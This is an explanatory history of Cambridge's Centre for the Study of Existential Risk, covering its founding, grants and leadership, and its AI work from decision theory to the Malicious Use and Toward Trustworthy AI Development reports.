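# Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2017 and its work on AI

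## The Centre as it stood in 2017

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is an interdisciplinary research group at Cambridge University. Its staff study dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They also advise governments and companies on reducing these dangers. Three people founded the centre in November 2012: Huw Price, then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had co-founded Skype. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us* page. Since 2023 the centre has been part of a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH).

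In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, defined an *existential risk* as a threat that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This includes disasters that people survive, such as a nuclear war that left the planet in such a state that the survivors could not rebuild. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's account of CSER's influence for a national assessment of research, illustrates the difference with the Black Death. A plague on that scale would be a disaster for the people alive at the time, but if it also derailed civilisation, later generations would lose too. *Systemic risk* refers more to how a disaster happens than to how large it is. A failure in one system,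 such as food or finance, spreads to others and causes a much larger breakdown.

### Announced in 2012, staffed from 2015

Concern about AI brought the founders together. Price met Tallinn by chance, and Tallinn told him that, when he felt pessimistic, he thought an accident involving AI was a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price was impressed to hear this from someone with a solid career in the industry, and he introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had published a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. But the centre they proposed had a wider remit from the start. When the University of Cambridge announced the plan, it named biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change alongside AI.

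The Centre was announced well before its funding arrived. Tallinn gave seed funding, and in January 2013 the founders and their collaborators applied to the European Research Council for a large grant under the title "A New Science of Existential Risk". The reviewers ranked the bid highly but, CSER reported, the council did not select it in the final round. A bid to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also failed. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then managing the project alongside a job at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that worked on the same problems. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, he called the European bid a long shot because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline.

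A reader asked Ó hÉigeartaigh why the founders did not pay for the centre themselves. He replied that Price and Rees were not wealthy enough and that Tallinn was already supporting several other organisations. He added that a centre funded by respected academic funders would probably look more reputable than one funded by its own organisers. This reasoning was sound, because reputation was a large part of what Cambridge could offer a subject that many academics still took for science fiction. But relying on academic funders tied the centre to the restrictions of academic grants. In the meantime, two private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, paid for lectures, workshops, outreach and the writing of more grant applications.

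Those applications began to succeed in 2015. On 22 March, CSER advertised up to four fixed-term postdoctoral posts on a two-year project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" (*Postdoctoral researcher*, CSER, 2015). Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google, started in September. Yang Liu, who works on decision theory (the formal study of how an agent should choose), joined that autumn. Bonnie Wintle followed in February 2016 to run horizon scans, structured exercises in which experts propose, score and discuss emerging issues to find those that deserve early attention.

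A larger grant, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, started on 1 October 2015. The foundation records an award of $2,744,668 over three years for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, with Price as project director. CSER used the grant to advertise four more posts: one on how to evaluate extreme risks, one on the culture of science, one on responsible innovation, and an academic project manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh left Oxford to become full-time executive director. Price became academic director on half-time funding and kept his chair in the philosophy faculty.

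### Living on grants

Cambridge pays professors such as Price from central funds, but most of CSER's researchers relied on funders who paid their salaries for a fixed period, usually as part of a named project. When the project ended, the researcher needed new funding or a new job. The Templeton grant, for example, supported Liu's work while he was at CSER, according to the *Yang Liu* page of CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that first housed CSER. He later moved to the university's new AI centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where his profile, also titled *Yang Liu*, credits the Leverhulme Trust and the Isaac Newton Trust.

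Most of this money is earmarked for a named project or subject. A director who decides that AI has become more urgent than population ethics cannot move a salary from one to the other. The subjects studied at a centre like CSER therefore depend on both which bids funders accepted and what its leaders think matters most.

Earmarking also makes it hard for such a centre to hire administrators, fundraisers and communications staff. Cambridge works out a "full economic cost" for every project. In the worked example in its *Costing and pricing* guidance, the researcher, equipment, travel and consumables come to £259,150, and a share of buildings, facilities and pooled labour adds £92,382. Indirect costs, which include management, personnel and finance departments, libraries and central computing, are added to these. Research councils pay 80% of the full cost, while charities often pay only direct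 costs, and the university writes off the difference as a discount. A charity that paid only the first sum in the example would leave the university to find the £92,382 and all the indirect costs. According to the Cambridge Research Office, the government makes up part of the gap, but that supplement is for estates and indirect costs in general, so a small centre that wants its own fundraiser still has to find someone to pay for the post.

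Funders' current rules suggest how tight this can be. A 2025 Leverhulme Trust scheme for ordinary research projects pays for staff who work directly on the research. The Templeton World Charity Foundation generally caps overheads at 15% of a budget and projects at 36 months, and it will not make a follow-on grant above $262,871 without a robust plan for at least half the money to come from elsewhere. Its rules may have been different in 2015, though CSER's grant ran for 36 months.

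The shortage was already affecting CSER in autumn 2015, when Ó hÉigeartaigh described the academic project manager post as the centre's biggest bottleneck. CSER advertised the job as a postdoctoral role combining research with administration, so that it could charge the post to the Templeton project. This was a sensible workaround, but it worked for only one post, and a year later the centre was again looking for a project manager.

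### The baseline: summer 2016

The best account of the centre before 2017 is CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for supporters in the effective altruism movement, a network of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He reported that the centre had grown from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. He named seven researchers and the two directors, so the eight presumably include one director. Tatsuya Amano, a specialist in environmental risk, was to arrive in September 2016.

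Despite its growth, CSER had enough money for most of its planned activities only until mid-2018, and without new grants its overall funding would end in September 2018. CSER could not use most of its existing grants for project management, communications, fundraising or administration, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it was worse off in this respect than similar organisations. He therefore planned to spend the next two years raising money for the period after 2018 rather than expanding much further. CSER's *Fundraising Success* describes the later grants that carried the centre towards 2024.

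CSER listed ten current research priorities:

| Priority | People named |
|---|---|
| Decision theory and AI | Yang Liu, Huw Price |
| Milestones in AI | an early-stage working group |
| Framework for global catastrophic risks, built around systems critical to survival | Shahar Avin |
| Horizon scanning and methods for pooling expert judgement | Bonnie Wintle, Bill Sutherland |
| Biotechnology governance and biosecurity | Catherine Rhodes |
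| Population ethics and policy | Simon Beard, Partha Dasgupta |
| Extreme risk and the culture of science | Huw Price, Adrian Currie |
| Disaster law and the governance of risky technologies | Julius Weitzdörfer |
| Responsible development of risky technologies | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Martin Rees |
| Climate risk indicators | none; a workshop was in progress |

Two of the ten were explicitly about AI, and only one of those had a researcher's name beside it. Some of the others, such as the responsible development of risky technologies, could include AI without being mainly about it. Similarly, one of the seven workshops planned for that autumn was on AI, a meeting on law and policy that CSER was helping others to organise at a machine-learning conference. The rest covered population ethics, climate data, gene drives, investment and climate change, bioengineering, and risk in general (with a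 government department).

CSER's leaders wanted to add six priorities for the following year, four of which concerned AI: technical research on AI safety, AI strategy and policy, the governance of lethal autonomous weapons and, only as a possibility, the overlap of AI and cybersecurity. AI thus made up two thirds of the proposed additions, compared with about a fifth of what the centre's staff were doing in 2016. But CSER's current funding was already committed, and it expected to pursue the first two AI subjects with a new centre that had its own money.

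By July 2017 the group had grown again. CSER (2017) named fourteen people in a photograph from a staff away-day, though this count is looser than the 2016 one because it includes Rees and a research affiliate. At the away-day, the team discussed, among other things, how to choose between opportunities and what the centre's next phase should look like.

### The AI centre next door

The new centre was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at CSER with CRASSH. CSER's notice *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), which announced the award on 3 December 2015, already described CFI as a stand-alone centre that would collaborate with CSER. CFI launched in October 2016 and had branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Price directed it, and the Cambridge machine-learning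 professor Zoubin Ghahramani was his deputy.

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave CFI £10 million over ten years. The grant is also reported as $15 million, its value in US dollars, as in Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*. The Leverhulme Trust (2023) later confirmed in its accounts that each of its research centres receives £10 million over a decade. At the exchange rate when the grant was announced, it was worth about $1.5 million a year, compared with roughly $915,000 a year from CSER's Templeton grant. CFI had to share its money among four universities, but its grant lasted ten years, while CSER's main grant lasted three.

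CFI's AI agenda was to be broader than CSER's. Ó hÉigeartaigh described CSER's interest as catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. CFI would keep long-term safety at its core but add nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons, and philosophical questions about different kinds of intelligence.

The division was clearest in hiring. In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER would recruit a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy the next spring. By the following summer, CSER was saying only that it "may" recruit someone, for either AI policy or AI milestones, if it could find a suitable candidate. CFI, meanwhile, was about to recruit five postdoctoral researchers in Cambridge, to start in April 2017. They would work on technical AI safety (research on making AI systems behave as intended), AI roadmapping, AI policy and responsible innovation,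 and philosophy. AI policy is part of what people in the field now call AI governance, which covers research and advice on the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that shape how AI is built and used. Ó hÉigeartaigh also expected to raise money for further AI safety projects under CFI's name. The two centres shared Price as a director, and they later set up a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR).

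### Breadth and the AI work

CSER covered a broad range of risks both when its founders announced it and when it hired its first team, and by the end of 2016 most of the new AI posts in Cambridge were going to CFI. Its many later publications on climate, biology and systemic risk therefore extended its original breadth rather than departing from an initial focus on AI safety. It remains unclear whether the breadth that CSER kept and extended after 2017 strengthened or diluted its AI work.

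The answer depends on whether one measures *AI share*, the fraction of a centre's staff or output devoted to AI, or *AI volume*, the absolute amount. In summer 2016, one of CSER's seven named researchers below the directors worked mainly on AI. If the centre had grown to twenty researchers with two on AI, its AI share would have fallen from one in seven to one in ten while its AI volume doubled. The answer also depends on whether one counts the five planned CFI posts in Cambridge together with CSER's seven researchers, which would bring the combined group's AI share to half.

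CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* sets out the centre's argument for breadth. Its main grant rested on the hypothesis that studying these risks together in one centre, with close links to technologists and policymakers, would produce insights that separate efforts would miss. If so, methods for pooling expert judgement or lessons from the governance of biotechnology ought to improve the AI work.

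Dilution is harder to identify because funders earmark grants. A grant for climate research does not take a salary away from an AI researcher, since the centre could never have spent that money on AI. The subjects compete only for resources that are not earmarked, which in 2016 were the directors' time, a very small operations staff and a little flexible money. A fall in AI's share of the centre's work is therefore weak evidence of dilution. Better evidence would be a fall in the amount of AI work, or signs that AI projects stalled because the people running the centre were busy with something else.

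## The refinancing and change of leadership after 2018

CSER still had money after September 2018, when its early grants were due to end. Late that year, CSER (2018) reported to its Management Board that it had hired two postdoctoral researchers, an administrator, and a senior research associate to manage its academic programme. One of the postdocs, Luke Kemp, was joining Managing Extreme Technological Risk, the first Templeton project, whose grant had been due to end that autumn. Either some of that money remained or CSER had found more for the same work. The administrator and the senior research associate also eased a staff shortage that had troubled the centre since 2015.

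The centre was still raising money for what it called its "next stage" in June 2018, when two of its staff, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, met donors in San Francisco. CSER later announced in *Fundraising Success* that the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports education and research at Cambridge, had awarded a five-year grant, and that philanthropists and foundations had added matching funds. Together with other new grants and renewals, this money was to pay for the centre's research from 2019 to 2024. CSER said it had gone from a "start-up" research group to an established part of the university.

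### Dating the grants

*Fundraising Success* is undated, but CSER probably published it in late 2019 or early 2020. In it, CSER thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder of work on humanity's long-term survival whose earliest listed grants date from the third quarter of 2019. CSER cited climate change, biodiversity loss and powerful new technologies as reasons for urgency but did not mention COVID-19, which a centre that studied pandemics would hardly have left out after March 2020.

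The Isaac Newton Trust had decided earlier to fund CSER. The trust's *Strategic Awards prior to 2019-20* lists CSER among the recipients for 2016–19, but its *Annual Report 2018–2019* does not list CSER among the new strategic grants, so the award was made between July 2016 and June 2018. In the trust's *Annual Report* for 2017–18, its director, Laurie Friday, mentioned an application for "funding to secure the future of a major research Centre". Friday did not name the centre, but the description fits CSER. If this was CSER's bid, the trust approved it between November 2017, when it invited applications, and June 2018, a few months before the centre's overall funding was due to end.

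CSER was lucky with the timing of its bid, which would have had a much smaller chance two years later. The Isaac Newton Trust's money comes mainly from Trinity College, and in 2015 the trustees decided that they had built up more unspent income than a charity should hold. They set up the strategic grants to spend some of it, and committed £2.6 million in 2016–17 and £1.9 million in 2017–18. By the time of the trust's *Review of funding priorities July 2019* (2019), the extra money had run out. The trustees cut the yearly budget for strategic grants to £500,000 and expected to make only one or two.

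### A grant for researchers in any field

CSER did not give the size of the Isaac Newton Trust grant in its notice. In 2017–18, applicants could ask for up to £1 million over five years, but the trust's strategic grants averaged less than £300,000 in both 2016–17 and 2017–18. The trust describes CSER's award as money for postdoctoral fellows.

These were probably the posts that CSER (2020) described in its February 2020 report. The centre had recruited up to three research associates and one senior research associate on a grant that ran until August 2024, which would fit a five-year grant that started in September 2019. If each researcher cost £50,000 a year, four would cost about £900,000 over four and a half years. The trust must therefore have given CSER far more than its average grant, or the matching donors must have paid much of the cost.

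CSER invited applications for these posts from any relevant field, and new staff could join its existing research or start work on other risks. The grant had to be spent on researchers but not on a particular subject, which was unusual for the centre. Because CSER could have filled all four posts with AI researchers, this is one of the few cases where work on other risks could have displaced work on AI.

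The trust preferred to help start new projects and committed to them for no more than five years, so CSER would have to replace the grant in 2024.

### The second Templeton grant

The Templeton World Charity Foundation also funded CSER again. Its *Explore the projects we've funded* lists an award of $1,606,435 for a project called "A Science of Global Risk", which ran from December 2019 to November 2022. That is about $535,000 a year, or around three fifths of the first Templeton grant.

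The project's premise was that researchers usually study climate change, nuclear war and other global risks separately, although these risks do not arise in isolation. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, CSER would develop tools for forecasting risks and modelling the connections between them, work with others on practical policies, and build a community of people who could use the research. The foundation gave the malicious use of AI as an example of a global risk, alongside pandemics and biodiversity loss.

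By February 2020 CSER had recruited three people for the project. Lara Mani, who had studied video games as a way to communicate volcanic risk, would work on outreach. Clarissa Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist who had contributed to projects at the Biological Weapons Convention, would work on public policy. Catherine Richards, an engineer, became a part-time research assistant to Martin Rees. None of them specialised in AI, but Templeton was funding work on global risk as a whole.

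### Private donors

The other funders that CSER thanked were the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment and four with broader interests: the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the investment firm Ahren Innovation Capital and an individual donor, Luke Ding. CSER did not say how much any of them gave or what the money was for. The Blavatnik name was attached to a series of public lectures, including one in November 2019 on the Svalbard seed vault. CSER also did not name all its funders. In 2018 it had a new Schmidt Sciences project on extreme risks from chronic disease, and it hired Lauren Holt, who had a background in zoology and ecology, partly to support that work.

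Three of the funders were particularly concerned with AI or existential risk: the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Berkeley group is an American charity that helps university researchers with services and purchases that are hard to arrange through their institutions. The Future of Life Institute later recommended a $1 million grant and helped pay for a new director, according to its *University of Cambridge*.

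The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants in detail. It also organises grants from other donors, chiefly CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The table combines the fund's figures with the other known grants of the period.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Newton Trust | not stated | five years, probably from September 2019 | postdoctoral fellows |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | December 2019 to November 2022 | "A Science of Global Risk" |
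| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $40,000 | third quarter of 2019 | general support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $50,000 | fourth quarter of 2019 | general support |
| Jaan Tallinn | $20,000 | fourth quarter of 2019 | general support |
| Jaan Tallinn | $20,000 | first half of 2020 | CSER's collaboration with the Berkeley group |
| Jaan Tallinn | $145,000 | first half of 2021 | general support |
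| Jaan Tallinn | $37,000 | first half of 2021 | CSER's collaboration with the Berkeley group |

The grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund total $312,000, about a fifth of the second Templeton grant. But they were all for general support, so CSER could in principle spend most of the money on the support staff that its other grants rarely covered. In February 2020 the centre still wanted more administrative staff and planned to recruit them as soon as it could. A small general grant may therefore have been more useful to CSER than a research grant of the same size.

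The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists a personal gift of $20,000 from Tallinn to CSER in late 2019. Six advisers estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and the funders decided how much weight to give each adviser. The recommendations came to about $2 million, of which CSER's share was $70,000, or 3.5%, though the fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons. CSER was among the smaller recipients of its co-founder's money in that round. Tallinn's recommended gifts also included $130,000 for a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster.

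### Rhodes and Ó hÉigeartaigh

CSER announced its change of directors in *Fundraising Success* and said the reason was the growth of its research portfolio. Catherine Rhodes, who worked on biosecurity and the governance of biotechnology, became executive director. She would also lead a collaboration with BioRISC, a biosecurity initiative at St Catharine's College. Her predecessor, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became co-director and took charge of AI:FAR, the programme shared with CFI.

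Rhodes and Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the notice on behalf of the whole team. They did not mention Huw Price, the academic director in 2016, who seems to have been less involved in running the centre by then. He had directed the first Templeton project, but Rees directed the second. Price was still active in CSER's AI research. In July 2018 he and Yang Liu led a workshop in Munich on decision theory and the future of AI, and they planned another for the following summer.

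The centre also had a Management Board, and staff wrote a report for it about every six months. CSER published versions of these reports, listing new staff, events and publications. They are useful for judging the reorganisation because they cover the periods just before and after it.

### Was AI moved to the edge?

The reorganisation could look like a demotion for AI. The man who had run the centre now led a programme that belonged partly to another centre, and a biosecurity specialist took over from him. CSER was also hiring mainly in other fields. In late 2018 it announced the arrival of Kemp, who had worked on climate policy, and Holt, and expected Asaf Tzachor to join for about a year to study the global food system. The three Templeton recruits followed in early 2020, and none of the six came to work mainly on AI.

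But AI work was growing before the change. Only one of the seven workshops planned for autumn 2016 was about AI, while all five workshops or sets of workshops that the centre reported for the second half of 2018 dealt with it at least in part. They covered decision theory, foresight with the Singaporean government, cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems, propaganda, and the meaning of general intelligence. The comparison exaggerates the growth, since some of these subjects were only partly about AI, but it shows that CSER's staff were bringing AI into their work on other risks.

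Risks from AI were one of CSER's four research areas in 2018 and remained so in CSER (2019) and the report of February 2020, alongside biological risks, the global environment, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. According to the 2020 report, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo had hired John Burden on a separate grant to study different forms of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a very wide range of tasks) and their risks. Burden was finishing a doctorate in computer science and would start in July 2020. Of the twelve papers and reports that CSER summarised, one was about openness in AI research and another about AI that transforms society. A third, on the use of personal data to influence people, was closely related. This is a small sample from a few months, but it does not suggest that AI had become marginal.

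Ó hÉigeartaigh no longer had the main responsibility for running CSER. He was still its co-director, though, and the centre did not say how he would divide his time, so he cannot be called a full-time leader for AI. His undated profile, AI: FAR's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*, gives his post as programme director of AI:FAR and describes him as a former executive director of CSER. Rhodes had to run the centre while leading its biosecurity collaboration. On balance, the reorganisation probably helped the AI work, since it gave AI, unlike biosecurity, a senior leader with more time for it.

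The drawback was that AI:FAR would need its own money, and donors who cared about AI could fund other groups in Cambridge. In the first half of 2021, Tallinn gave $145,000 to CSER and $1 million to a research group led by David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who had recently joined the university. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, made a similar choice that spring. Its *May 2021* (2021) lists a grant of up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing at Krueger's new AI safety laboratory. The fund gave $6,917 for a research assistant to help Avin and Jess Whittlestone with their work at CSER.

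## The Malicious Use report and the turn from AI theory to governance

CSER's AI research began in philosophy, with Yang Liu and Huw Price's work on decision theory, the study of rational choice. Avin and Whittlestone worked on AI governance.

### Decision theory and AI

In *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"* (2021), Liu, Hartmann and Price pointed out that machines increasingly make decisions with serious consequences, from selecting the news people see to recommending who should get parole. They asked how to train machines to decide rationally and how to make those decisions understandable to humans.

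Liu and Price studied what an agent can believe about its own next action. For example, can a woman who is still deciding whether to accept a job think it 70% probable that she will? Some philosophers, including Price, have argued that she cannot, because "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One argument for this view depends on how we measure belief. Following the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, we might say that someone who would pay up to 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains thinks that rain is 70% probable. But if we offer the woman a ticket worth £1 if she accepts the job, she can make it pay out by accepting. If she otherwise has no preference, she should buy the ticket at any price below £1 and then take the job. We therefore can't use the price she would pay to measure how likely she thinks she is to accept.

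In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2018), Liu and Price agreed that the thesis holds on Ramsey's model but showed that it fails on a simple extension of that model. They concluded that many disputes about the thesis are about how philosophers use words such as "intention" and "belief". In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), they proposed a valid core for the thesis. Alan Hájek had rejected the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rebutting many of the main arguments for it and suggesting several uses for beliefs about one's own choices.

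The puzzle matters for AI because a machine that plans ahead needs a model of the world, and its own future actions are part of that world. Its designers have to decide whether it should assign probabilities to those actions. According to CFI's programme, Johannes Treutlein spoke at a 2018 workshop in Munich about a related puzzle, how "Newcomblike problems" differ between humans and machines. In Newcomb's original problem, a very reliable predictor has put a large sum in one of two boxes only if it expects you to take that box alone. This is a thought experiment for humans, but anyone with a copy of an AI program could predict its choice by running the copy.

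The Munich workshop was the second in a series that CSER, CFI and the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy started at Trinity College, Cambridge, in July 2017. CSER said the first meeting was meant to build a research community and identify useful projects. Most of the organisers' contacts were in philosophy, but PhilEvents' *Decision & AI 2017* lists Pedro Ortega of Google DeepMind among the speakers. For Munich, the organisers planned to bring in quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference, according to CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A third workshop followed in Canberra in 2019, and Covid prevented a fourth in Beijing in 2020.

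The series created links between disciplines and led to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Its effect on the safety of AI systems is harder to see. Its subjects were several steps away from the work of engineers, and by 2018 some were only loosely connected to AI risk.

CSER in effect passed this research to its neighbours. Liu continued it at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), where Price remained academic director until October 2021, according to the centre. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuation from 2020 to 2024, led by Stephan Hartmann in Munich and Jacob Stegenga in Cambridge.

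### A workshop on bad actors

CSER began working on AI governance before its theoretical work had finished. On 19 and 20 February 2017, five months before the first decision-theory workshop, CSER's Shahar Avin and Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute chaired a meeting in Oxford, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The meeting led to the report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published a year later with Brundage and Avin as lead authors.

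The Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and CFI organised the workshop together. The 36 listed participants included computer scientists, lawyers, and specialists in drones and cybersecurity, as well as CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn and staff from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. They met under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. On the first day they heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to think of possible attacks and defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and other experts for comment.

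The report has 26 authors. Seven were at the Future of Humanity Institute, four at CSER and three at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Others came from universities, think tanks, the security company Endgame and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights.

CSER's four authors were Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield. Neither Avin nor Beard was working mainly on AI in 2016. CSER therefore produced a major report on AI with researchers it had not hired as AI specialists. This is good evidence that a centre with a broad remit can produce more work on AI without creating new AI posts, at least when its researchers' grants are flexible enough.

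### How AI changes threats

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm from technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They excluded accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. They also largely left out superintelligence, although it was one of CSER's main reasons for studying AI.

The central argument of the Malicious Use report starts from some general properties of AI. An AI system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and its owner can run many copies of it. It may also do some tasks better than any human. Other people can quickly obtain the software, and an attacker who uses it can stay anonymous and far from the victims. AI systems also have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. For example, an attacker might change a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a self-driving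 car misreads it.

From these properties the authors drew three conclusions about attacks:

- **Existing threats will expand.** More people will be able to carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets.
- **New threats will appear.** Attackers will do things that people could not do unaided, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, or will exploit the weaknesses of AI systems.
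- **The typical attack will change.** It will be more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

Phishing shows how the argument works. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same fraudulent message to many people, and very few fall for it. Spear phishing is more effective because the criminal researches each victim and writes a personal message, perhaps in the name of a friend. This takes skilled labour, so it is worthwhile only for valuable targets. If AI does the research and writing, the criminal can send convincing personal messages to many people, including those who were never worth a skilled attacker's time.

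*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* applied this reasoning to three areas of security. In *digital security*, it predicted that AI would help attackers find flaws in software, avoid detection and impersonate people. It cited an experiment in which researchers at the security company ZeroFox built a system that wrote tweets to match each user's interests and persuaded many users to click on a link.

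*Physical security* covers attacks on people and infrastructure with drones and other robots. Groups such as Islamic State were already using human-piloted drones, and the report argued that autonomy would let one person do more damage. It predicted that attackers would have the advantage for some time, because drones were cheap and widely available while defences such as radar and nets were expensive. Manufacturers were one possible point of control, since a single company, DJI, had about 70% of the world market for consumer drones.

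In *political security*, the Malicious Use report warned of surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake video. Authoritarian governments already collected data on most of their citizens but often could not afford to analyse it all, and AI would reduce the cost. Truthful public debate might become harder in democracies. Face-swapped "deepfake" videos began to spread online in late 2017, before the report was finished.

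*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not predict whether attackers or defenders would win overall. It expected defence to do best where the solution was clear, needed little new coordination and suited the interests of those who had to pay for it. Software companies, for instance, have good reasons to find flaws in their products before criminals do. It suggested that protecting people from manipulation would probably be much harder than protecting computers. It also said that its authors still disagreed on many points.

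### Recommendations and forecasts

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers should take account of possible misuse when they choose what to study. The field should borrow methods from disciplines with more experience of technologies that can do both good and harm, such as computer security. It should also bring a wider range of people into the discussion, including civil society groups and businesses that use AI.

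These recommendations are sensible but so broad that few people would oppose them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was more contentious in its list of research priorities, which questioned the custom of publishing AI research openly. It suggested studying whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publication, or share them only with trusted organisations. It also raised the option of "central access", in which customers use an AI system through its provider without getting the technical details. The report did not endorse any of these options. Openness helps researchers build on each other's work, and the report warned that companies should not use security as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Leading AI companies now sell access to most of their strongest models through something like central access, though other developers release models that anyone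 can download.

The forecast about cyberattacks has held up well. In early 2018 the Malicious Use report found no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. By late 2026 security agencies in Britain and the United States were warning about a sharp rise in attacks by people using AI, some of whom relied on cheap downloadable models. Most of the attacks were familiar, but faster and cheaper. So far, the report's prediction that AI would expand existing threats has proved more accurate than its prediction that AI would create new ones. Fabricated video has also become part of election campaigns, as the report warned.

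This success should not count for too much, because the report gave few dates and no probabilities. A prediction that criminals will eventually use a powerful new technology is unlikely to be wrong. The report looked five years ahead, to early 2023, and the rise in attacks that the agencies described came well after that. It was more useful for explaining why AI would help attackers than for predicting when.

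CSER's staff based advice on the Malicious Use report. Avin briefed officials in Britain and elsewhere, and he and Belfield pointed to the report's recommendations when they responded to the European Union's draft ethics guidelines for AI. CSER said that this "helped influence" the final guidelines but did not identify a passage that had changed.

Luke Kemp, whose background was in climate policy, worked with Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zoe Cremer on advice to a United Nations panel about the global governance of AI. The panel chose their submission as one of five, out of more than 150, to highlight at an online meeting. Avin ran more than a dozen exercises in which participants, some from leading AI companies, acted out possible futures for AI.

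### From misuse to checking developers' claims

The 2018 report was mainly about criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. Avin and Brundage next turned to the companies that build AI. On 5 and 6 April 2019, Avin helped lead a workshop in San Francisco on how AI developers could earn trust. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) followed a year later, with 59 authors from 30 institutions. Avin and Belfield were two of its five lead authors. Brundage had by then moved to OpenAI.

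*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* was first planned as a paper about trust in general. The group writing it did not have expertise in every aspect of trust, so they narrowed the subject as reviewers commented on drafts. The paper came to focus on *verifiable claims*, meaning statements precise enough to be proved wrong and open to evidence. An outsider could check the claim "We tested this system for these specific faults before releasing it", whereas "We will act in society's interests" is too vague.

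More than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organisations followed them. This was a problem for competing developers as well as the public. A company that wants to spend longer on safety may fear that its rivals will cut corners and get ahead. If each company can check what the others are doing, it has less reason to rush.

Many of the proposals in 2020 developed questions from the earlier report:

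| Subject | *Malicious Use*, 2018 | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its flaws | Developers should use it extensively | Developers should also share their methods and tools |
| Reporting flaws | Does AI need its own procedures for confidential reports? | Developers should pay outsiders who find flaws, and share information about incidents |
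| Secure hardware | Could AI chips have features that prevent copying or help with audits? | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips |
| Monitoring resources | When is it feasible to monitor hardware, talent, code and data? | At least one AI lab should measure the computing power behind a project in detail |

Brundage and colleagues grouped their ten recommendations into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Third-party auditing is an institutional mechanism. A company may have good reasons to keep its code and data secret, but secrecy also allows it to hide problems. An independent auditor could examine the confidential material and report whether the company's claims were accurate, as auditors do in finance. Brundage and colleagues did not settle who should pay for this, and asked for a task force to study the options.

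One *software* mechanism is an audit trail, a record of how people designed, trained and used a system. The paper compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder. After an accident with a self-driving car, investigators could use the record to trace what went wrong. Industries such as nuclear power had established standards for such records, but AI did not yet.

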